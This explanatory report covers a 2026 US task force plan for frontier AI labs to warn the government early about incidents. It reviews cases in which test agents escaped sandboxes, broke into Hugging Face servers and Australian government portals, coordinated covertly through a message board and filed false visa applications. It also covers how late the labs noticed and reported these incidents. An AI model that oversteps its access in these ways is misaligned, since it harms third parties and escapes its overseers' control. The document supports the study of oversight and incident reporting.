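# The Super Intelligence Force's plan for early warnings from frontier AI labs

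## What is the Super Intelligence Force, and what did its first meeting decide?

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates US government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about security breaches and other problems.

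The most important companies here are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier lab usually learns of trouble before outsiders do, because it tests its models before release and can observe much of what users do with them afterwards. If someone steals a model or finds a way around its safeguards, officials depend largely on the lab to tell them.

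"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law permits. For now, the order keeps the definition of artificial intelligence in Title 15 of the US Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people set. That includes film recommenders as well as frontier models. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to send Congress wording for an updated definition,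 a deadline that passed on November 28.

### Origins and leadership

Before Trump formed the task force, technology leaders had publicly expressed alarm at the speed of AI development and the risk that AI could go rogue. Trump had largely dismissed those warnings, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). At the end of September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding set of safety commitments, with six companies. He announced the task force days later, on a Sunday. A meeting with leaders of the country's largest AI companies had taken place the previous week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

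Trump announced the task force on Truth Social and said it would build on the accord. Its first purpose, he said, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) also quoted a second purpose, to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". The task force is to handle the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also listed consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

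Four officials lead the group, and all of them kept their existing posts:

| Leader | Office | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | Oversees and coordinates the US intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Enforces consumer protection and competition law |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Manages the federal civilian workforce |
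| Emil Michael (vice chair) | Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering | Runs military research and serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer |

Early reports disagreed about who led the force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Clayton and Ferguson as the two heads, while *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called Kupor a co-chair. After the first meeting, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described Clayton as the chair and Michael as a vice chair. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that the force would also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force answers directly to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

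Clayton's career is relevant to a plan that relies on companies to report their own problems. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, a notice from Clayton's own office, lists two earlier posts. Clayton was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell their investors, and United States Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor for a district that includes Wall Street. The intelligence office was created after September 11, 2001, when investigators found that agencies had failed to share and connect warnings about the attackers. Clayton's background and current office therefore involve both company disclosure and the pooling of warnings, though this doesn't settle how Clayton will treat AI companies.

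### The decisions of October 15

The task force began by adopting its charter, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* on the evening of the meeting. Counted from October 15, the window closes on February 12, 2027. Curi had mentioned the same 120 days on October 6, before the charter existed, but gave no starting date. Counting from Trump's announcement would give an end date of February 1, but the later date is better supported because both Gold and Stan tie the start of the window to the charter. The window covers the task force's work as a whole and ends with recommendations to the president. It would be a guess to treat February 12 as the date by which Michael's reporting system must be running.

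The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that brings in experts from outside the government. According to the announcement that Gold obtained, the report will cover three areas:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.** AI can help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. It can also help defenders repair them.
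- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** "Dual-use" describes knowledge or technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.
- **Model control and accountability.** The phrase is the least precise of the three. It plausibly takes in both whether developers can keep their models within set limits and who answers for the result when they fail.

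The council's report and Michael's reporting system are separate but overlapping assignments. The report is to evaluate kinds of risk, and the system would carry news of particular events. A good account of the risks would help officials decide which events need an urgent notice, and they could check that account against a record of real events. If both projects have the same 120-day period, neither can draw much on the other before it ends.

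The meeting also led to a working group on the accord. Clayton will run it with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity policy. Later, in early December, the six companies set deadlines under the accord for hiring outside auditors, adopting control standards and holding board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

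The early-warning plan began with Michael's assignment. According to Stan, the system should give the government "early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". A breach is unauthorized access to a company's systems, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The term also covers a lab's model getting into someone else's systems. Hacks overlap with breaches. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Stan was paraphrasing the assignment, so his list is better evidence of its general scope than of its legal boundaries, and it is unclear how much "other issues" covers.

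Clayton gave a looser account the next day in an interview with the business channel CNBC. The meeting had set up protocols, a risk study and various committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), which drew on the interview. The meeting gave Michael the task of building the reporting system, but despite the mention of protocols, the rules for reporting were apparently not yet in place. Stan wrote the same day that Michael "will build" the system.

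The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan relayed. This fits what Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* four days after the meeting, that the task force was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. This constrains the early-warning plan. Without new legislation, Michael can ask the labs to report voluntarily, or an agency can look for authority in existing statutes. That same week, the task force's leaders had nonetheless warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

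### The division inside the administration

Officials close to Trump disagree about how much the government should oversee frontier labs. Shortly before the first meeting, Curi wrote that Bessent and Wiles were among those who favor some oversight. Both had worked behind the scenes to encourage it, including through a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews new models. Unnamed sources told Curi that the department had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

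Curi placed Michael himself on the other side, along with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They worry that oversight could slow the development of models, and that new regulation could reduce the competition frontier companies face. A company with thousands of employees can pay for lawyers, tests and paperwork more easily than a start-up can, so a rule meant to restrain the largest labs may protect them from competitors. This makes some officials suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. The competition argument is stronger against licensing or lengthy pre-release testing than against a duty to report serious problems, which costs little until something goes wrong and can be limited to the largest developers.

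Michael, who is building the reporting system, belongs to the camp that is warier of regulation. But Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that in June 2026 Michael argued that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation, and called the weaponization of models concerning. Early warning is compatible with both views, because a lab can keep working after it reports a breach, whereas having to wait for approval would delay every model it releases. Michael's caution about regulation is more likely to affect the details, such as how many kinds of problem a lab must report and whether it faces consequences for failing to report them.

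Kupor, who came to government from Silicon Valley, played down the split. "There is no daylight between the president and anyone else", Kupor told Curi, adding that "we need to win". Kupor argues that the technology changes too fast for legislation, and that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that has unintended consequences. That is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to avoid a reporting system, which is one way for a government to keep its knowledge current.

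Kupor and other officials rely largely on companies to police themselves, rather than on new rules. They believe outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards have consequences under securities law severe enough to rival traditional government oversight. Directors who have received a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know, and a company that misleads investors about a serious risk can face lawsuits and action by the SEC. But securities law mainly protects investors. A company could fully inform its board, avoid misleading the market, and still not tell the government about a stolen model for weeks. An early-warning system would address that delay.

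Kupor also suggested that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies, but cautioned that it was too early to know. Such a division could require a lab to notify several agencies about a single event. Kupor's first task was to gather views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

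## Which incidents led the government to ask for early warnings?

The immediate cause of the government's request was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications to the State Department. The case became public in October 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Often, no one outside the companies involved learned of a break-in until months later.

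The models were working as agents, able to run programs, use websites and take many steps without a person approving each one. The labs were either training them or running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A cybersecurity evaluation typically asks an agent to break into a practice target. Labs try to run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet and the lab's other systems. They also switch off some of the safeguards used in the public versions to measure the model's full ability. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent with hacking skills and few safeguards can reach real computers.

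### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on hacking exercises. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet on July 8 by exploiting software that gave them limited access to outside material. Agents in several test runs then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises. On July 11 they entered the servers that run Hugging Face's live service, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

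OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as a byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the exercises. Nobody at the company had told them to carry it out. The research institute METR later reviewed the agents' behavior and found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

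Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network, and on July 20 its staff connected that activity to the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI waited until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm the incident. By OpenAI's own account, it did not know for the first four of those days that its agents were responsible.

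OpenAI had received earlier signals, though. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software they later used to get out. The responders took the software offline and rebuilt it with new protections, and OpenAI reported the flaw to its maker. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

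There is little independent evidence on those missed signals. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis is a substantial outside check on the attack, but it does not cover the alerts of May and June, so the public account of those alerts comes mainly from OpenAI.

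### Practice targets with real names

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models had compromised real organizations, and it published its findings on July 30 (Fortune, 2026). The earliest incident dated to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

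Anthropic had meant the exercises to take place entirely in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real one. Claude got into the real systems using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

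According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, Anthropic said that Claude "treated the real systems it found as pieces of the exercise" and had not deliberately tried to escape. This explanation of its own model's behavior suits Anthropic, but the live connection and the shared name make it plausible.

Google's case was very similar. In May its Gemini models broke into three companies during a test run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the practice target again had the name of a real company and that Irregular had accidentally left internet access on. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public source in the other two. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Gemini reportedly retrieved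 no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Irregular said it had notified the relevant labs in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but did not confirm the incidents publicly until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. That was at least seven weeks after Irregular's notice.

Irregular also confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues had led to similar incidents involving other labs' models. A person familiar with the matter said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. One contractor's mistake could therefore affect several competitors, none of which could see the others' test records. If the same setup was behind Anthropic's April incident, a prompt notice to a shared body might have led Irregular to correct it before the Gemini tests in May.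 But apparently nobody noticed the April incident until July.

### Australian government websites

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its training and evaluation records for other victims and found that its agents had accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the main breach to June 18, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The task wasn't a hacking exercise, so confusion between a practice target and a real one can't explain the breach.

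Smalley and Greig reported that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Breaches also affected the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI had judged a further incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to disclose because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". In early October, OpenAI revealed another hack into an Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

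OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August but did not notify the Medicare agency until September 10. Albanese complained that OpenAI had relied on a single email to a generic government inbox. He told the public about the breaches on September 23. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account and had needed time to investigate. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

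OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breaches "a new kind of cyber incident". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

US agencies had been targets too. Smalley and Greig reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website. The agents also copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorization from the people training them.

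### The visa applications

The Anthropic test model filed one nonimmigrant visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when they came to light. Anthropic's tests also produced a fabricated homicide report, which went to authorities in Philadelphia. Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process.

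Unlike the other cases, this one apparently involved no break-in. State Department officials said nobody had hacked the department's network, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an article on a news aggregator. The model had filled in a form that is open to anyone. The harm was that it put false information into a real government process, and in Philadelphia that information could have wasted detectives' time.

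AiSeek also reported that Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the government itself, then acknowledged it publicly on the night of Friday, October 9. AiSeek compiles its stories from other outlets, so these dates are less certain than the number of applications, which EconoTimes also reported.

### How long discovery and notification took

The table gives the best available dates. "Unclear" means that there is no reliable date for when a lab first told a government.

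| Case | Began | First noticed | Government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8 | By Hugging Face, no later than July 13; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Unclear | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic and three organizations | April | By Anthropic, late July | Unclear | July 30 |
| Google and three companies | May | Apparently by Irregular, which told the labs in late July | Unclear | September 18 |
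| OpenAI and Australian agencies | June 18 | By OpenAI, mid-August | September 10 | September 23 |
| Anthropic and the State Department | May | By Anthropic, late September | By October 9 | October 9 |

The delays below are ranges where only the month is known. "Mid-August" means August 15, and "late" in a month means the 21st onward.

| Case | Start to discovery | Discovery to government | Start to public |
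|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 5 days or less for Hugging Face, 12 for OpenAI | Unclear | 8 days (the attack), 13 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic and three organizations | 82–120 days | Unclear | 91–120 days |
| Google and three companies | 51–91 days | Unclear | 110–140 days |
| OpenAI and Australian agencies | About 58 days | About 26 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic and the State Department | 113–152 days | 18 days or less | 131–161 days |

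Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed an incident before the lab did. It is a technology company with its own security staff, and the agents had taken over dozens of its servers. A lab or its contractor discovered the less conspicuous incidents, two of them only because the lab reviewed old records. Governments and companies with weaker defenses might never have noticed.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach. Australia's government waited 84 days to learn of it, and OpenAI didn't know either for about the first 58. A duty to report promptly could have removed most of the remaining 26 days, but it could have shortened the first 58 only if it also pushed the lab to look sooner. Better monitoring could save more time. OpenAI now has automated systems that check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. It estimates that these would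 have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing what the agents went on to do.

### The October warning

The task force's leaders responded to the visa case with a statement telling all AI companies to report any rogue behavior involving their products and to remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the group's first "action" and a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

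No official text of the statement appears to be public, so its wording comes from the press. Stan reported that all four of the group's leaders told "all SI companies" that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. According to AiSeek, the leaders also directed Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected institutions and to remedy the harm.

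The statement most likely dates from October 9. AiSeek gives that date, and Gold was already writing about the statement early on October 13. Stan wrote on October 16 that the leaders had sent it "this week", which is hard to reconcile with AiSeek's article, first published on October 12. If October 9 is right, the warning came six days before the task force's first official meeting.

The statement is best understood as a demand with no legal force of its own, although AiSeek described it as a binding regulation that replaced voluntary oversight with mandatory reporting. Officials cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress, and it usually has to propose a rule and take public comments before the rule can bind anyone. AiSeek itself acknowledged that the administration had not specified an enforcement process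 or penalties, and the October 15 meeting did not take up any new rules. The officials who issued it do run agencies that have other ways to put pressure on a company, and existing laws may separately require a lab to report some incidents.

The phrase "delayed notification" describes the visa case rather poorly. If AiSeek's dates are right, Anthropic took at least 16 weeks to notice the first application, then told the government less than three weeks later. The phrase fits OpenAI's conduct in Australia much better, and that episode was still in the news, as Kwon had faced Australian lawmakers three days before the likely date of the warning. The leaders were plausibly thinking of all the summer's incidents, though Gold's account ties their statement to the visa case alone.

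An order to report immediately also leaves practical questions open, such as which office should receive the notice and how much a lab must know before sending it. OpenAI's email to a generic inbox in Australia shows how a notice can go wrong even when a company sends one. The warning depended on a reporting system that did not yet exist, and Michael was assigned to build it on October 15.

### Faulty test environments or new behavior?

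Commentators disagree about the cause of these incidents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the labs built faulty test environments, not that the models outsmarted the labs, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. Some in Washington had taken Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of its Mythos model for marketing. Thallam takes no position on those claims and writes that the work of making the world safer is the same whether or not they are true.

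The incidents at Anthropic and Google support this argument well. Someone left a connection open, and someone gave a practice target the name of a real business. A human security tester with the same instructions might have attacked the same company. Anthropic also said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior.

Conventional failings also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared login credentials, and on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Aviv Nahum, co-founder of the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic held "a very traditional security lesson in a new context", which is never to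 make something responsible for containing itself.

But the Hugging Face attack is also the hardest case for Thallam. The agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox through flaws that nobody had known about, so security teams could not have repaired them beforehand. Older standards offer a partial answer, which is to put several independent barriers in an intruder's way so that one unknown flaw is not enough. OpenAI drew the same lesson. Even so, agents had found another route within days of OpenAI closing one in early July.

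The cooperation among the agents was even more unusual. Agents in separate test runs left notes for one another, passed on stolen credentials and built on each other's discoveries, using a message board that nobody had set up for them. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which partly explains this behavior. OpenAI concluded that agents' behavior can take novel forms that don't fit neatly into traditional categories of safety or security incident, and it is adding an internal procedure for escalating such behavior. The details support OpenAI's description of the behavior as novel, even though a company has an obvious motive to call an embarrassing failure unprecedented.

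There is also some evidence that what happens once a gap exists depends partly on the model. Gemini stopped when it recognized that its targets were real. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their exercises, even though they knew it was an outside service. The tests differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a bad test environment alone doesn't explain the difference. Nor does it explain why an agent with a research question about medicine spending chose to break into a government portal when an open connection gave it the opportunity.

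Thallam's claims about prevention are therefore better supported than those about causes. After the Australian breaches, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and supplied stored copies of web pages instead. A similar measure would probably have stopped most of the year's incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. It would have helped less at OpenAI in July, when agents defeated the controls on their internet access. It also won't help once a lab releases an agent to customers, who want it to use the live internet. The lab then depends on the model's own behavior and the safeguards around it.

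The disagreement affects the early-warning plan mostly by changing how soon a lab should report a problem. If faulty test environments are the only cause, it may be enough for a lab to report each escape and repair the gap. If the models' tendencies are also a cause, officials would also want to hear about something like the June 27 alert, when agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Thallam's diagnosis is compatible with reporting, and the article suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

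## What would AI labs have to warn the government about?

Officials have not said which events a lab would have to report. The best public guide is still Stan's paraphrase of Michael's assignment, which lists breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". At a further task force meeting on November 12, Michael gave an update on national standards under which developers would report "safety incidents" and exchange cybersecurity information, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). "Safety incidents" may be a narrower category, because an incident normally means that something has already gone wrong, while an early warning can also concern something that might. But the phrase comes from press coverage of a spokesperson's statement, so it may not be a definition.

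The task force also discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks on themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Those reports would complement the labs' own, since a victim sometimes notices an attack first, as Hugging Face did.

The October list describes what happened but not who did it. In a hack, for instance, the culprit could be a thief who copies a lab's model weights, the lab's own agents, or a customer who uses the lab's model to attack a hospital. Officials would need different information from the lab in each case, because the lab is the victim of the thief, responsible for its own agents, and perhaps only a supplier to the customer.

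"Jailbreak" covers an even wider range of incidents, from a user tricking a chatbot into swearing to a user obtaining instructions for growing a pathogen. It is also unclear whether a lab would have to report a jailbreak as soon as it learned of the technique, or only once someone had used it to do harm.

"Other issues" may be the most important item. The visa applications that prompted the October warning involved no break-in and no known jailbreak, so they could only fall under this item.

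### Five kinds of event

Sorting events by who acted and whether harm followed gives a clearer picture than the October list.

The most familiar kind of event is an attack on a lab. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the lab's monitoring and remove its safeguards. Other attacks look almost like ordinary use. An April 2026 White House memo described evidence that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale "distillation" campaigns against American AI (Fortune, 2026). Distillation means sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. No single question reveals the campaign, so a lab may struggle to say when it began.

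Customers can also misuse a model, with or without a jailbreak. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. These include a state-sponsored espionage operation that used AI and the nonconsensual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single deepfake would hardly justify notifying a national security official, but thousands an hour indicate that a safeguard is missing or has failed.

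Most of the year's known incidents involved a model acting outside its instructions. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, emphasized that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini are harder to classify, because people had told those models to attack a fictional company and they attacked a real one with the same name. A lab that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that its model had done as it was told. Officials could prevent this by asking whether the lab's staff intended the result, not whether the model followed its instructions literally.

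A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. For example, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had also built their message board inside Artifactory, a tool for managing software packages, and used it in the months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Organizations disagree about whether such events count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events that caused harm. Other high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but the paper found no widely adopted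 equivalent for AI. A reporting channel alone doesn't fill this gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their arrangements, assesses whether near misses are covered separately from whether a channel exists.

The last kind is a capability warning, a notice that a model can do something dangerous, sent before anyone has been harmed by it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US early-warning system, took its definition from a 2023 executive order. The order listed three examples of abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health:

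- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal independently complained that such definitions are too vague. For instance, the list gives no measure of how much easier a weapon must become before a lab has to tell anyone.

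### How the known cases fit

The table assigns the main publicly known cases to the five kinds and compares them with the October list.

| Case | Kind of event | On the October list? | Where the model was running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Model outside its instructions | Yes | Internal test |
| OpenAI's agents use a message board and forbidden internet access before the attack | Near miss | Arguably, as a breach of OpenAI's own systems | Internal test |
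| Claude and Gemini break into six organizations | Model outside its instructions | Yes | Tests, some with outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's agents enter Australian government websites | Model outside its instructions | Yes | Training or internal test |
| OpenAI's agents fail to breach the Department of Education | Near miss | Arguably, as an attempted hack | Training or internal test |
| Anthropic's tests produce visa applications and a false homicide report | Model outside its instructions | Only under "other issues" | Internal test |
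| People make deepfakes with Grok | Misuse by customers | Only where they used a jailbreak | Public product |
| Foreign groups distill American models | Attack on a lab | Unclear | Mostly public products |
| AI discoveries weaken some cryptography | Capability warning | Only under "other issues" | Unclear |

Only three of the nine clearly match a named item on the list, and in all three a lab's own model broke in. Someone reading "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks" would probably think first of outsiders attacking a lab or tricking its model.

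It is also unclear how labs should count incidents. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications, which a lab could report as one incident or as 20. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents also breached two other organizations, which raises the same question. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of defining an incident. A lab that counts small events separately may never reach a threshold that the events would pass together.

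### Choosing a threshold

Users and researchers constantly find new jailbreaks, most of which are of no use to officials. If labs reported all of them, an analyst could easily overlook the one that gave users reliable help with a biological weapon. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites the example of the CyberTipline, the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. The proposal also explains that a vague definition of what to report can lead companies to report too much if they fear liability for staying silent, or to withhold a report if they doubt that legal protections cover it.

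Actual harm is the simplest threshold to apply, and European and Californian law mostly rely on it. It would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, but not of the weeks of warning signs beforehand. It also works only if the lab can see the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model helping someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights are gone, and never learn what happened next.

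A threshold of possible harm avoids this delay, but the lab has to estimate what might have happened, and it has reasons to estimate low. OpenAI judged one of its Australian incidents too minor to disclose. Measurable criteria would leave less room for such judgments. The European Union's rules for financial firms use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Rules for AI labs might use the number of outside systems a model entered, though that number would be little help in judging the theft of a model or the discovery of a new way to make a pathogen.

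Requiring labs to report only new kinds of incidents would exclude most jailbreaks, which are variations on known tricks, and would still have caught the agents' message board. But it could also exclude a second theft of model weights, which is as dangerous as the first. A lab also can't tell what is new to the industry without seeing other labs' reports, as the similar incidents at Anthropic and Google showed. And several experts consulted for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that a system that looks for sudden jumps can miss a series of small improvements that add up to a dangerous ability.

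The last option is to ask whether a safeguard failed. A lab can often answer that quickly and without guessing at consequences. But every successful jailbreak is a safeguard failure, so this threshold lets through the reports that officials most need to filter out. It can also miss serious events. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*), so only the sandbox around the agents could fail. A model could also turn out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens without any safeguard failing.

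None of the four works well alone, so the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested combine them. A lab would immediately report any help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control over a model, even if no harm had followed. This requirement is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Other events would qualify if the harm were severe enough. A near miss would count if it revealed a weakness that could affect other systems, and assessors would treat events with a common cause as a group.

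These criteria are a good starting point, and they handle the 2026 cases sensibly. The 20 visa applications would form a single group, and the faulty test setup behind Google's break-ins would count even if nobody had suffered harm, because other labs used the same contractor. But the test used only ten selected cases, which can expose blind spots but can't show how many harmless events would also meet the criteria. The criteria were also designed to decide when an incident needs an international response, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin didn't meet them. A national early-warning office would presumably want to hear about such a plot, so it would need a lower threshold.

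The next table uses invented numbers to show why it matters where that bar is set. Suppose frontier labs together record 10,000 safeguard failures in a year, 20 of them serious enough to concern national security, and an analyst needs four hours to assess each report.

| Threshold | Reports | Serious events reported | Serious events missed | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
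| Loose: any safeguard failure | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 9,980 | 40,000 |
| Middle: a failure that could cause severe harm | 400 | 18 | 2 | 382 | 1,600 |
| Strict: a failure that did cause harm | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 120 |

The middle threshold brings in 370 more reports than the strict one and catches eight more serious events, or about 46 reports per additional event. That is probably worthwhile if a serious event means a stolen model. The loose threshold brings in another 9,600 reports but only two more serious events, or 4,800 reports per additional event. The work would rise from less than one full-time analyst to about 20.

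The loose threshold's perfect score also depends on someone reading every report. If the office could assess only 1,000 reports a year and had no good way of choosing among them, it would expect to find two of the 20 serious events. It would find ten with the strict threshold and 18 with the middle one, which would still leave the staff time to spare.

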